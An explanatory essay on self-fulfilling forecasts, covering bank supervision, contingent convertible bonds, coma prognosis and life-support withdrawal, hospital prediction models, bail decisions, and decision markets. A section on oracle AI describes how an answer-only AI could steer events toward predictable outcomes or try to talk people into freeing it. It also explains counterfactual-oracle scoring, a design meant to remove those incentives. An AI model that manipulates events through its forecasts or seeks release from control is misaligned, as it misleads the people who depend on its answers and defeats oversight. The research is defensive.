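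Suppose a central bank's inflation target is 2%. Forecasters know that inflation will be 4% unless the bank raises interest rates, but the bank does not. If they trust the bank to succeed, they forecast 2%, so the bank sees no reason to raise rates and inflation is 4%. If they forecast 4%, the bank raises rates and inflation is 2%.

A milder policy has a consistent forecast. If the bank lowers inflation by 1 point for every point the forecast is above 2%, a forecast of 3% comes true, but inflation is still a point above target. If the bank lowers it by 9 points instead, a forecast of 2.2% comes true, but an error of 0.1 points in the forecast changes inflation by 0.9 points. As the bank gets closer to its target, the forecasts vary less, so it has to rely on smaller differences between them.

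Bernanke and Woodford also warned that policies close to the strict version were likely to have undesirable properties, and that rules based on forecasts were especially prone to several consistent outcomes. They accepted that private forecasts may contain useful information, but concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy. Like the supervisor, it needs information that does not already include its own response.

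### Bonds that turn into shares

After the financial crisis, many economists and regulators became interested in contingent capital, which is debt that converts into shares when a bank gets into trouble. Conversion reduces what the bank owes without using public money. If bondholders receive many new shares, the original owners lose much of their stake, so they and their managers have a reason to avoid excessive risks.

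Some economists wanted the bonds to convert automatically when the bank's share price fell to a set level. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, showed that such a bond may have no consistent price, or more than one. A working version, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (2010, revised 2011), contains a simple example. A bank has one share and owes 90 to ordinary bondholders and 10 to holders of the convertible bond, both due today. The bond converts if the share price is 5 or less.

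| New shares on conversion | Bank's assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 7 | Neither |
| 2 | 106 | 6 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

With three new shares, bondholders give up a claim of 10 and get shares worth 15 at the trigger price. Conversion takes 5 from the original shareholder, so the price can fall below the trigger because investors expect conversion. With one new share, bondholders get only 5, and the shareholder gains. Conversion then lifts the price above the trigger, which means conversion should not have happened. With two new shares, bondholders get 10 and nobody gains or loses at the trigger price, so there is always one consistent price.

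Getting the terms right is harder before the debts are due, because the bond is then usually worth less than its face value. In another example from the working version, the unconverted bond is worth 5.83. Two new shares, worth 10 at the trigger price, are too many, and the original share could trade at either 6.67 or 4.17. The right number of new shares would be about 1.17, but this changes whenever the bond's value changes, so a bank could hardly write it into the contract in advance.

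Sundaresan and Wang's main theorem, which allowed for sudden jumps in the value of the bank's assets and for costly bankruptcy, stated that there is a single consistent price only if the new shares, valued at the trigger price, are worth exactly as much as the unconverted bond whenever conversion could occur. Under that condition, conversion could never punish shareholders, which removed much of the bond's appeal.

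They also warned that two possible prices invite manipulation. Bondholders who would gain from conversion could sell the shares short to push the price down to the trigger, then settle their trades with the new shares. Shareholders would have a reason to prop the price up. In 1994–95, traders similarly pushed against each other over the price of certain Venezuelan bonds, because some options paid out if the bonds reached a set price. At the peak of this trading, about 20% of the bonds changed hands and their price rose by 10%.

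### The correction

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof of that theorem. The two values have to match only at the moment of conversion, so a bond can punish shareholders and still have a single consistent price if trading is continuous. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, independently reached a similar conclusion for more general cases.

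The share price need not jump at the trigger because traders see conversion coming. As the bank's assets lose value, traders mark its shares down for the loss that conversion is likely to bring, so the price already includes that loss when it reaches the trigger. The bank in the table has no such period of gradual adjustment, because its debts fall due at a single moment.

This makes punitive bonds more workable than Sundaresan and Wang thought, but real contracts may not meet the condition. They point out that a contract has to compare the price with the trigger at specified times, such as the close of each trading day. Glasserman and Nouri found that several prices can be consistent when time moves in steps. In one of Sundaresan and Wang's calculations with daily checks, the bank's equity could be worth anywhere from 5.86% to 6.46% of its initial assets, a difference of about a tenth. The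 model in the correction also leaves out sudden jumps in asset values, which are common in a crisis.

The correction does not help bonds whose conversion benefits shareholders, since these can still have no consistent price. Raising the trigger can solve this problem. In the example with one new share, raising it from 5 to 10 would make the exchange fair. *Contingent Capital with Stock Price Triggers in Interbank Networks* (2020) extends the result to financially linked banks. At least one set of consistent share prices exists if every bank's trigger is at or above the fair level, but if even one trigger is too low, no such set exists for some asset values. Triggers above the fair level can still produce two outcomes. In one example, the second bank's bond converts in only one of the outcomes, and that conversion saves the first bank.

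### Ways to restore the information

A supervisor or a bond contract can avoid this circularity by using a quantity that the intervention or conversion does not affect. *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (McDonald, 2011) proposes a bond that converts only if the bank's share price is low and an index of financial institutions also meets a trigger condition. One bank's conversion barely moves such an index. But when the index condition is met, conversion depends on the bank's own share price, so the circularity returns. If many banks issued these bonds, their conversions together could also move the index.

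Traders' expectations of a rescue do not raise accounting ratios, such as a bank's equity as a share of its assets. But Sundaresan and Wang note that these ratios reflect a bank's past condition and that managers can manipulate them, as Lehman Brothers did. Before the crisis, the ratios of many troubled banks gave no warning.

Bond and colleagues consider several ways to get more out of market prices:

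- The supervisor could watch share and bond prices together. This rules out the mistaken outcomes that appear when the supervisor's information is moderately good, but it does not help when that information is poor.
- Publishing the supervisor's own estimate has the same benefit and the same limit. Banks might also become less willing to open their books to a supervisor who publishes what it learns.
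- Traders could buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes. If a bank trades at 110 and the contract at 1, the bank is worth 90 without help. If the contract trades at 0, the bank is worth 110. This works however little the supervisor knows, provided everyone can verify whether an intervention took place.

A supervisor could also commit to a gradual rule based on the price alone. Suppose the chance of a rescue is 100% at prices up to 90 and falls steadily to zero at 110. A bank worth 90 then trades at 100 with a 50% chance of a rescue, and one worth 80 trades at 95 with a 75% chance. Every price now corresponds to one underlying value. But the supervisor learns that the first bank is worth 90 and must still not rescue it half the time. If traders thought the supervisor would break the rule and always rescue such a bank, the price would stop being informative. Bond and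 colleagues prove that any such commitment forces the supervisor to depart from the preferred policy over a range of bank values at least as wide as the benefit of intervention at the cut-off, which is 20 points here.

All these results assume that traders' knowledge reaches the price. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (2009), Bond and Goldstein argue that it may not, because a government that acts on prices can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. A trader who discovers that a bank is weak would normally profit by selling its shares, but a rescue would shrink that profit. In the published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, they conclude that a government should limit its transparency in some respects.

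### What issuers chose and what experiments found

By November 2011, no bank had issued a convertible bond with a trigger based on the market value of its shares, according to Sundaresan and Wang. In 2009, Lloyds issued a convertible bond that converts if the bank's core capital falls to 5% of its risk-weighted assets. Rabobank set its trigger at an equity ratio of 7% in 2010. Credit Suisse used a 7% trigger in 2011 but also let the Swiss regulator order conversion, and Canada's regulator preferred to leave the decision entirely to regulators.

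Regulators with discretion may delay because of political pressure or fear of a false alarm. If they look at share prices when deciding, they also face the inference problem that Bond and colleagues describe.

Because there were no bonds with market triggers to study, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2014) tested the idea in a laboratory. Prescott reports that 424 undergraduates took part at Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010 and 2011. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market‐Price Triggers* compares a fixed price trigger, a regulator who decided after seeing prices, and a regulator who could also see a prediction market on conversion. As expected from theory, the first two arrangements led to inefficient trading and conversion errors. The prediction market made only a modest difference, although in theory it should have solved the problem.

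A later experiment, *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion* (2017), found that regulators made fewer errors than a fixed trigger when conversion reduced the value of existing shares, especially if the regulators had information of their own. This fits the theory, because a regulator can rule out the second price that an automatic trigger allows. When conversion raised the value of existing shares, the fixed trigger produced fewer errors in the same settings. The participants were student volunteers rather than professional traders, and a real bank's bondholders would have far more to gain from pushing a price across its trigger.

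## Life support and bail decisions that produce or hide the outcome

Doctors sometimes act on a forecast in a way that ensures it comes true. Many patients revived after a cardiac arrest stay in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. If tests suggest that a patient will not recover, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, so nobody can find out whether the tests were right.

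*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors expect him to have a lasting disorder of consciousness if he ever wakes. Letting him die can be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, his death makes it look correct, and his doctors cannot learn from the mistake.

### A worthless test with a perfect record

Suppose 100 patients are in a coma, and 40% of them would survive if treatment continued. A worthless test labels a random 50 of them hopeless. Doctors withdraw life support from those 50, who all die. They keep treating the other 50, and 20 survive.

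| | What the records show | What would happen if doctors kept treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who die | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Other patients who die | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Survivors whom the test had flagged | 0 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

The test appears to be right about every patient it flags, but the true figure is 60%, the same as the death rate among all 100 patients under continued treatment. Researchers usually judge such tests by their false-positive rate, the share of patients who could recover that the test flags. Here that rate appears to be zero but is actually 50%. A larger study would make the wrong figure look more certain without correcting it.

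Excluding patients whose treatment doctors withdrew would not help, because no flagged patients would remain. Real doctors follow tests less mechanically, but the flagged patients they keep treating may be unusual, for example younger than the rest. Researchers could instead count every withdrawal as a possible recovery. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) calculate that this would raise the share of good outcomes in their data from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

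They also describe how the loop affects doctors, who learn to make prognoses by seeing how earlier patients fared. Each death after life support is withdrawn seems to confirm that the outlook was poor, which makes the next withdrawal easier to justify.

### How many patients might have recovered

In a trial at 151 North American hospitals between 2007 and 2009, 4,265 patients survived at least an hour in hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 919 of them within about three days because they expected severe brain damage. Researchers matched almost all of the 919 with similar patients whose treatment had not ended that early for that reason. Of these comparison patients, 25% survived and 16% left hospital in reasonably good condition. If the same pattern holds across the United States, such early withdrawals might account for about 2,300 deaths a year, including nearly 1,500 people who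 could have recovered well.

The estimate could be too high, because the researchers matched patients on age, medical history and the circumstances of the arrest, but not on coma depth or brain test results. Some comparison patients may already have been waking up. The estimate could also be too low, because doctors later withdrew treatment from some comparison patients.

Elmer and colleagues asked experts what would have happened to patients if life support had continued. They used one centre's records of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died after life support was withdrawn, or died from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have held back some treatment. Groups drawn from 38 international experts studied each case, including the original brain scans, and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and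 leaving hospital alive.

In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. The median estimate was below 1%. In 16% of cases, all the experts who reviewed the case put the chance at 1% or more, and in 14%, at least one put it at 10% or more. So most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but a minority had a chance that many families would want to know about.

The experts had learned to judge prognosis from the same circular evidence, and they knew that the patients had died. As a check, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and no expert gave any of them less than a 25% chance of recovery. But those patients' files continued up to discharge, so they may have contained clear signs of recovery.

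The timing of life support withdrawals is also worrying. A quarter of those made on neurological grounds came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, but half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake.

### Hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment

Data from places where doctors seldom withdraw life support can partly fill in the table's right-hand column. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, used patient registries from South Korea and Italy to do this. They started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after the arrest. They looked for Korean and Italian patients with a similar risk of withdrawal and the same number of unfavourable signs under European guidelines. These signs come from eye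 reflexes, EEG recordings of brain activity, the brain's response to a nerve stimulus, a blood test for nerve-cell damage, and brain scans.

For patients with at least two unfavourable signs, the pessimism was justified. None of the 133 matched Korean patients or 69 matched Italian patients could live independently after six months, although their doctors had kept treating them. Between 15% and 25% were still alive, all with severe disability.

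The results were very different when Lagebrant and colleagues included patients with fewer unfavourable signs. Among all the matched patients, 18% of the Koreans and 26% of the Italians had a good outcome, compared with at most one patient in the withdrawal group. The patients who recovered had no more than one unfavourable sign, and the guidelines treat the prognosis of such patients as indeterminate. Lagebrant and colleagues also estimate, in what they call an exploratory analysis, that up to 18% of such patients might have recovered well with continued treatment.

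The comparison is better than the North American one because it takes test results into account, but it still relies on matching people in different health systems. The trials mostly enrolled patients whose hearts had stopped because of heart disease, while the registries included all causes. Many patients had no suitable match, including more than half of those with two or more signs. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who cannot or will not withdraw life support may still treat a patient less intensively if they think the case is hopeless. If so, the loop would be weaker in these countries but still present.

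In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single tests in the first week had wrongly pointed to a poor outcome for some of these 33. Eye reflexes were absent in 5 of the 29 tested, and the EEG looked very poor in 2 of 19. By the end of the second week, the latest eye-reflex results were wrong for 1 of 33 and the latest EEG results for none of 20. One patient who recovered had two unfavourable signs in the first week but none by the second.

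Goetze and colleagues had to exclude 39 patients because doctors withdrew their treatment within the four weeks. Their test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly under continued care. A model based on the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. This makes it less likely that the study missed many recoverable patients, though no one could check the model against what would have happened to them if treatment had continued. Doctors also knew the test results and could still limit treatment after four weeks.

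The number of patients who recover limits how much these studies can prove. When a test gives no false positives among 20 such patients, as the EEG did in the second week, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%. In one survey, medical staff were comfortable with a rate of at most 0.1% for withdrawing life support. To support a rate that low, researchers would need about 3,000 recovered patients with no false positives. The Korean, Italian and German groups together had about 540 recovered patients.

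### What the guidelines require

Under current guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before making a neurological prognosis, and should combine several kinds of test. Under the 2021 European recommendations, an unconscious patient with fewer than two unfavourable signs has an indeterminate prognosis. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the plan for a study within a large trial that follows these recommendations, rules out withdrawing life support before 72 hours if the only reason is a poor neurological prognosis. Doctors can withdraw it earlier for other reasons, such as the patient's previously stated wishes.

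Waiting reduces mistakes because patients have time to wake and sedatives have time to wear off. The evaluation is still circular, because a death after life support is withdrawn on day five appears to confirm a bad test just as a death on day one does. The evidence that the two-sign rule works comes from places where doctors kept treating patients who met it.

The plan for a related trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, partly separates the prognosis from the decision about life support. An outside physician who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis and gives no recommendation about life support. The treating doctors still make the decision.

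Practice often departs from the guidelines. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. Delaying withdrawal can accidentally reveal mistakes. According to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, some patients recovered well after doctors postponed withdrawal to allow organ donation.

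Longer treatment also has drawbacks. In the hospitals that rarely withdrew life support, about 10% to 12% of matched patients survived with severe disability, compared with 4% in the trials. Some patients would not have wanted this, and a family can reasonably choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible. Families need an unbiased estimate of the chance of recovery, which they cannot get from records shaped by earlier withdrawals.

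### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals also use prediction models to decide who gets treatments that are scarce or have serious side effects. They often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who will do well from those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

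A model can have a good AUC after it comes into use without helping patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

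Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy only for good forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up. Taking treatment away from the patients with the worse forecast widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes them easier to tell apart. Likewise, the worthless coma test's AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.81 once doctors act on it.

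Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Now it treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. If the outcome is good, such as survival, and treatment doesn't make it less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall. The policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group it was helping or introduces treatment that hurts a group. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past data.

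The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose that without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A hospital that had treated neither group starts giving the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If the hospital looked only at the AUC, it might abandon a policy that was working.

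In this setting, what a change in the AUC means depends on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now:

| Earlier practice | Patients treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Those with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Those with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
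| Treated no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Most hospitals do not fit the table exactly, because their doctors were already treating some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases, and models with more than two groups, to later work. But in their simulations, some models harmed patients while their AUC rose, even under ordinary assumptions and without extreme treatment effects.

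Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after it comes into use has not affected outcomes. Either the hospital treats patients as it did before, or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A model that improves care should therefore become miscalibrated, so a hospital cannot simply require good calibration either.

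Retraining the radiotherapy model on the new records would make the harm permanent. The retrained model would predict 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 20% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from the second group, and both forecasts would continue to come true. The model would be stable in the same sense as the bank's forecast of 25% defaults.

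Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes instead of relying on a model's accuracy. In the example, a hospital that tracked survival by tumour type would see it halve in one group. Comparisons over time can mislead when other things change, so they consider the best evidence to be a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers can use the model. They also recommend models that predict how each patient would do with and without the treatment. The hospital would have learned from such a model that radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumours.

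### Outcomes hidden by detention

After an arrest, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The decision depends partly on a forecast of whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. The court eventually finds out what released defendants do, but never what detained defendants would have done. Detention therefore leaves the forecast untested, rather than falsely confirming it as withdrawing life support does.

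Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others. The "label" is the outcome an algorithm needs to learn from, and earlier decisions determine which cases have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set a bail amount, which the defendant may or may not pay. So whether the court observes an outcome can depend on the defendant's money as well as the judge's forecast.

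The missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether an algorithm would do better than a judge. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them miss court or reoffend. An algorithm would also release 700, including 600 of the people the judge released, of whom 70 missed court or reoffended. It would jail the other 100 people the judge released, of whom 35 missed court or reoffended, and release 100 people the judge jailed. The algorithm is better than the judge if fewer than 35 of those 100 would have missed court or reoffended, but the records don't show how many would have, because the judge jailed them all.

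Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records can make the algorithm seem better than it is, because the judge may have had a reason to treat them differently. Two men may have the same age, charge and criminal history, but one of them may have threatened a witness in the courtroom. If judges notice such things, the jailed defendants are more dangerous than the released defendants with similar records.

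*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that researchers have developed various methods for filling in missing labels, and that deciding which labels are indeterminate requires knowledge of the field. Each of these methods substitutes an assumption for the missing observation.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others. In many courts, the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is on duty, so two judges who work the same shifts should see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the more lenient judge's records to estimate what some of the defendants jailed by the stricter judge would have done if released.

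Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. Judge A releases 900 and Judge B releases 700. To compare the algorithm with Judge B, researchers start with the 900 people Judge A released, whose outcomes they know. The algorithm then picks the 200 riskiest of these people to jail, leaving 700 released.

| | Released | Missed court or reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 180 |
| Judge B | 700 | 126 |
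| Judge A's releases without the algorithm's 200 | 700 | 100 |

The algorithm's choices lead to about a fifth fewer problems than B's with the same number of people in jail, and nobody had to guess an outcome to make the comparison. B's extra strictness achieved little in this example, since jailing 200 of A's releases at random would have left about 140 problems.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this idea to study judges in New York City. Misconduct in their data mainly meant missing a court date. They found that stricter judges drew their extra detentions from across the range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the riskiest of the remaining defendants. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce misconduct by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40% fewer people without increasing misconduct.

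Comparing judges is not enough for the second estimate. Jailing 40% fewer people means releasing many whom the judges jailed, including some whom even lenient judges would jail. The comparison can show what would happen if a lenient judge became stricter, but not if the most lenient judge released more people. For that, researchers again have to estimate outcomes that nobody observed.

### What the comparison assumes

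The comparison works only if the judges see similar defendants. If judge A works weekday mornings and judge B works Saturday nights, the difference between them may come from their cases rather than from how they decide. Researchers can compare judges within the same courthouse and shift, and check whether their defendants have similar ages and criminal records, but they cannot check for differences that were not recorded.

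Even with identical caseloads, the method gives the algorithm Judge A's help, because A had jailed 100 people before the algorithm made its choices. Suppose 60 of them would have got into trouble, and A could tell from their behaviour in court, although they looked ordinary on paper. An algorithm working alone might have released 70 of the 100, leading to 42 problems. If its other 630 releases did as well as those in the table, they would add 90, for a total of 132. The algorithm would then do slightly worse than B instead of a fifth better. The result in the table is therefore stronger evidence for using an algorithm to advise a lenient judge than for replacing the judge with an algorithm.

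The comparison also assumes that the judge and the algorithm have the same aim. A judge who worries mainly about violence may knowingly release someone who is likely to miss a court date. That release would count as a mistake in a comparison with an algorithm that predicts missed court dates. A judge may also release a single parent because detention would do unusual harm to the family, and a comparison based only on misconduct leaves out that harm.

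Researchers also often use differences in leniency to study the defendants about whom judges disagree. In the example, B jailed 200 more people than A and had 54 fewer problems, which suggests that 27% of those 200 would have got into trouble. This is correct only if B would also jail everyone whom A jails. Suppose B is a poorer judge of risk and would release 50 of the people A jails, 40 of whom would get into trouble. B must then be jailing 250 people whom A would release, and 94 of them, or 38%, would have got into trouble. In that case, 27% is not the rate for any actual group of defendants.

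In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) tested this assumption on radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. They found that skill accounted for 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions, and they warn that comparisons can be highly misleading if they attribute all such variation to differing preferences. Judges may well differ in skill too.

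Other researchers extend the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. In the example, 18% of the people B released and 20% of those A released got into trouble. A straight line through these points gives 21% if a judge released all 1,000 people, or 210 people. This implies that 30 of the 100 people A jailed would have got into trouble. But A's records are consistent with any number from 0 to 100, so without assuming a straight line, the total could be anywhere from 180 to 280. The extrapolation is safest when the most lenient judges release almost everyone.

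Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. To find out whether New York City judges treated white and Black defendants with the same risk differently, they needed the average risk of each group, including defendants in jail. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates was due to discrimination rather than differences in risk.

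*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the law may make some defendants ineligible for bail, so even a lenient judge's records can't show how they would behave if released. Standard corrections for missing outcomes assume that every kind of case has some chance of release, so they fail for these defendants. The paper suggests using experts' knowledge to fill in some of the missing outcomes where the experts' decisions are consistent.

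This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right. Experienced judges may all jail a certain kind of defendant because they once saw what such people did after release. But they may also share a belief that none of them has tested, just as doctors could consistently withdraw life support from patients flagged by the worthless test.

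## Using chance to separate a forecast from the decision it informs

Comparing lenient judges with strict ones reveals some of the outcomes that detention hides, without changing how judges decide. A more direct method is to use chance to keep the forecast from influencing a few cases. Researchers have proposed randomly hiding some of the answers that question-answering AI systems produce, and making some decisions at random when betting markets are used to advise on them.

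### Forecasts that confirm themselves

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still influence events because people act on its answers, though it sounds safer than an AI that acts for itself. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that if designers score an oracle on accuracy, it can do well by giving answers that make events easier to predict.

A forecast that makes itself true can be arbitrarily bad, even if people hardly react to forecasts. Suppose a charity's donors would give $1 million in a year with no published forecast. When the charity publishes one, a few donors give less, and the total is always 1% below the forecast. If it forecasts $1 million, it receives $990,000, which is a small loss. But the only forecast that comes true is zero, so an oracle that minimises its error will forecast zero and leave the charity with nothing. Real donors would not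 all stop giving because of a forecast, but the example shows that a weak reaction does not guarantee a tolerable result.

The oracle doesn't have to plan this. A forecast of $900,000 misses by $9,000 and a forecast of $1 million by $10,000, so training that rewards small errors would push the forecast down step by step. The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a parable about the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional machine that is built only to make predictions but might steer events through them. Keeping such a machine from modelling itself may not help. It could learn that some system makes forecasts that usually come true, work out what that system would forecast, and give the same answer.

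Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that the problem is that several answers may be self-consistent, so an oracle that picks one of them determines which future occurs. He does not consider influence a problem in itself, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

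1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw determines whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say 1 in 100.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle on how close it came.

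Write F for the true value, o for the answer and ε for the chance of erasure. With squared error as the penalty, the oracle's expected score is

−ε × (average of (F − o)² when nobody reads o).

Nobody reads o in those cases, so o cannot affect F. The best answer is therefore the average value of F when nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the company that forecasts how much of its programming an AI model will do could answer either 30% or 70%, and either would come true if people read it. If the draw erases the forecast, managers leave the teams alone and the share is 30%. A counterfactual oracle is scored only in that case, so an answer of 70% would miss by 40 points. The oracle would gain nothing when managers read the answer and made it true.

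Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for the worst case. They assume that a sufficiently capable oracle could always find an answer that persuades people to free it, and that it would prefer being freed to any other result. Even so, it would have no reason to give that answer, because people read it only after the oracle has shut down with a score of zero. The argument requires that the oracle can neither manipulate the automatic scoring nor predict the draw. If it knew that people would read its answer, it would expect to score zero whatever it said.

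Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. For that company, a forecast that people read would have been correct only if it was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for those people read.

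### What the unread answer leaves out

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody received its warning. This can be what the company with a limit of 10 misuse incidents needs to know. If the company would do nothing without a forecast, the oracle predicts 15 incidents. The company reads the forecast, adds safeguards and has 5 incidents, so the forecast turns out wrong but leads to the right decision. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should be self-negating in this way.

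But suppose the company is cautious and adds safeguards whenever it has no forecast to read. With those safeguards it has 5 incidents, so the oracle predicts 5. When the company reads that forecast, it adds no safeguards and has 15 incidents. Users therefore need to know what they would have done without the forecast before they rely on it.

The answer of 15 also doesn't show whether safeguards would work. To find out, the company would have to ask how many incidents to expect with safeguards, and add safeguards in some of the cases where the draw erased the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment when they haven't seen the answer.

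Erased cases may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. An organisation that loses its forecast may ask a second oracle, and the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again. The same problem can arise by accident if several companies run oracles and each erases answers independently. When one company's forecast is erased, people can still read the others', so the oracles could learn from one another and settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. A shared random draw would prevent this, but the companies would have to coordinate.

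Learning is also slow. If the draw erases 1 answer in 100, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the AI's model of the world. The AI works out its answer as if nobody would read it, but people read every real answer. This avoids losing any warnings, but it leaves no real erased cases to test whether the AI models an unwarned world correctly.

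### Decision markets and the launch that looks too good

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. A decision market makes the bets conditional on a decision. For example, traders might bet on whether a product launch will succeed, and get their money back if the firm doesn't launch. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson recalls describing such markets in 1999 and later using the name futarchy for government based on them.

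Suppose a launch succeeds with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones. The two are equally likely, and traders don't know which they will get. The firm finds out before it decides, and launches only in good conditions. The contract trades at 80 cents, because traders get their money back whenever conditions are bad. But if the firm launched regardless, its chance of success would be

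0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The price correctly reflects how often the firm's launches succeed, but it does not measure what launching would achieve. If a success earns $10 million and a failure costs $15 million, a board that took 80% as the chance of success for any launch would expect an average profit of $5 million. If it then launched regardless, it would lose $2.5 million on average. If traders knew that the board would launch regardless at any price above 60 cents, no price would be consistent with the board's response to it, as with some banks under an automatic rescue rule.

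*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early post, described this selection problem. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares it with studies of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner. Randomised trials suggest taking the vitamin has at most a small effect.

### Paying for forecasts about decisions not taken

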